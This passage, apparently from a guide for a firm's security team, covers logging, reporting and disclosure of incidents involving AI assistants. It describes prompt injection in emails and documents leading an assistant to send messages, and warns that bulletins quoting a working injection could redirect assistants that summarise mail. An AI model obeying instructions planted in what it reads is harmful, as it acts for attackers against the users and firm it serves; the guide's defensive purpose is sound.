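- What did you ask it to do?
- What did it do that you didn't expect?
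- Which document, email or website had it just read?
- Did it send, change or delete anything?

The security team has to find the rest in the logs. These need to include the full context and answer, the names of the retrieved documents, every tool call and its result, changes to the assistant's memory, and the versions of the model, system prompt and software. Without the context, an investigator may see that the chatbot sent an email but not which text prompted it to.

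If the chatbot has 2,000 conversations a day and each takes up 20 kilobytes, a year of logs needs about 15 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. Privacy is the harder problem, because the logs contain customers' questions and personal details. The firm should limit who can read the logs and set a date for deleting them. Keeping them for a month may not be long enough, since Anthropic found an incident from January only in August. As a compromise, the firm could delete the text of ordinary conversations sooner and keep records of tool calls for longer.

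Staff also need a safe way to submit suspicious text. If an employee forwards an email containing an injection to a mailbox that another assistant reads, the injection could affect that assistant too. A reporting form that no assistant can read avoids this.

People have a reason to keep quiet about security problems if they expect to be blamed. An employee who connected an unapproved assistant to a mailbox may be the only person who knows that it has sent a strange message. To report the message, they have to admit that they broke a rule, and they may face no consequences if they stay silent. Companies face a similar choice when sharing information exposes them to legal action.

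As an invented example, suppose 20 people use the same document store, and each has an independent 10% chance of noticing and reporting a false answer. The chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If fear of punishment halves each person's chance, the chance of at least one report falls to 64%. Fear would matter even more when only one person can see the problem.

The firm can promise not to punish anyone who promptly reports an honest mistake, and reserve discipline for deliberate harm or concealment. Managers have to keep that promise the first time somebody reports something embarrassing. Afterwards, the security team should tell whoever made the report what it found, so they can see it was worth making.

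### Too many alerts

More information can make staff less attentive. People in the experiments on agent permissions blocked fewer dangerous commands as the number of requests grew, and staff who receive too many bulletins could easily stop reading them carefully.

Messages also take time to read. A three-minute message takes 15 hours of staff time if it goes to all 300 employees, but one hour if it goes only to the 20 programmers. Sending one to everyone each week would take 780 hours a year, which is more than the firm's entire first quarter of training.

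The tracker should send an urgent message only when the recipient needs to act soon. A strict filter will sometimes discard an item that turns out to matter, so the deputy should look through the rejected items once a month. If staff often ignore a certain type of message, the tracker should check whether those messages are useful before sending more reminders.

### Published details that help attackers

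Security researchers usually tell the supplier about a flaw privately and publish the details after the supplier has fixed it. This worked for EchoLeak, but it is less reassuring for prompt injection in general, because attackers can reword a published malicious prompt and try it against other assistants with the same weakness.

Keeping everything secret has drawbacks too. The customers of other suppliers wouldn't know to check their own systems, and buyers couldn't judge whether a supplier's claims were true. Capable attackers can also find many of these methods themselves. Brodt and colleagues say that individual jailbreaks become less effective as developers update their models, so publishing an old one usually does less harm than publishing a new one.

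How much detail to share depends on what the recipient has to do. Operators need to know which source carried the malicious text, which permission the attack exploited and how to remove that permission. Testers may need the exact wording, which the firm can keep in a restricted file.

An all-staff bulletin should never include a working prompt injection. Some employees will ask an assistant to summarise their unread mail, and the assistant would then read the attacker's instructions in a message from the firm's own security team.
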